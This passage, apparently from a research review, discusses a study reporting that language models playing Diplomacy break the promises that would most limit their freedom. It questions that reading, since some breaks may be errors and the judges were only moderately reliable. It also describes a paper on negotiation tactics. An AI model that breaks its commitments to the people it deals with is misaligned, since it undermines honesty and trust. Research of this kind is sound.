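The researchers suggest that the models break the promises that would most limit their freedom. But the promises the models broke most often are also the hardest to carry out. A player can stay neutral by doing nothing, whereas a support order must match another player's move exactly, and untrained models often get support orders wrong. The judge also counted a failure to act as a broken promise, so some of these cases may be mistakes rather than betrayals. The judgments are only moderately reliable, with judges agreeing 84% of the time in a check on 50 messages.

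Researchers can also use full-press games to study how players negotiate. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) uses a language model to label the tactics in messages, such as sharing a plan for a move or reassuring another player about their position. It then examines how these tactics relate to success in the game and how much language models differ from people in their use of them.
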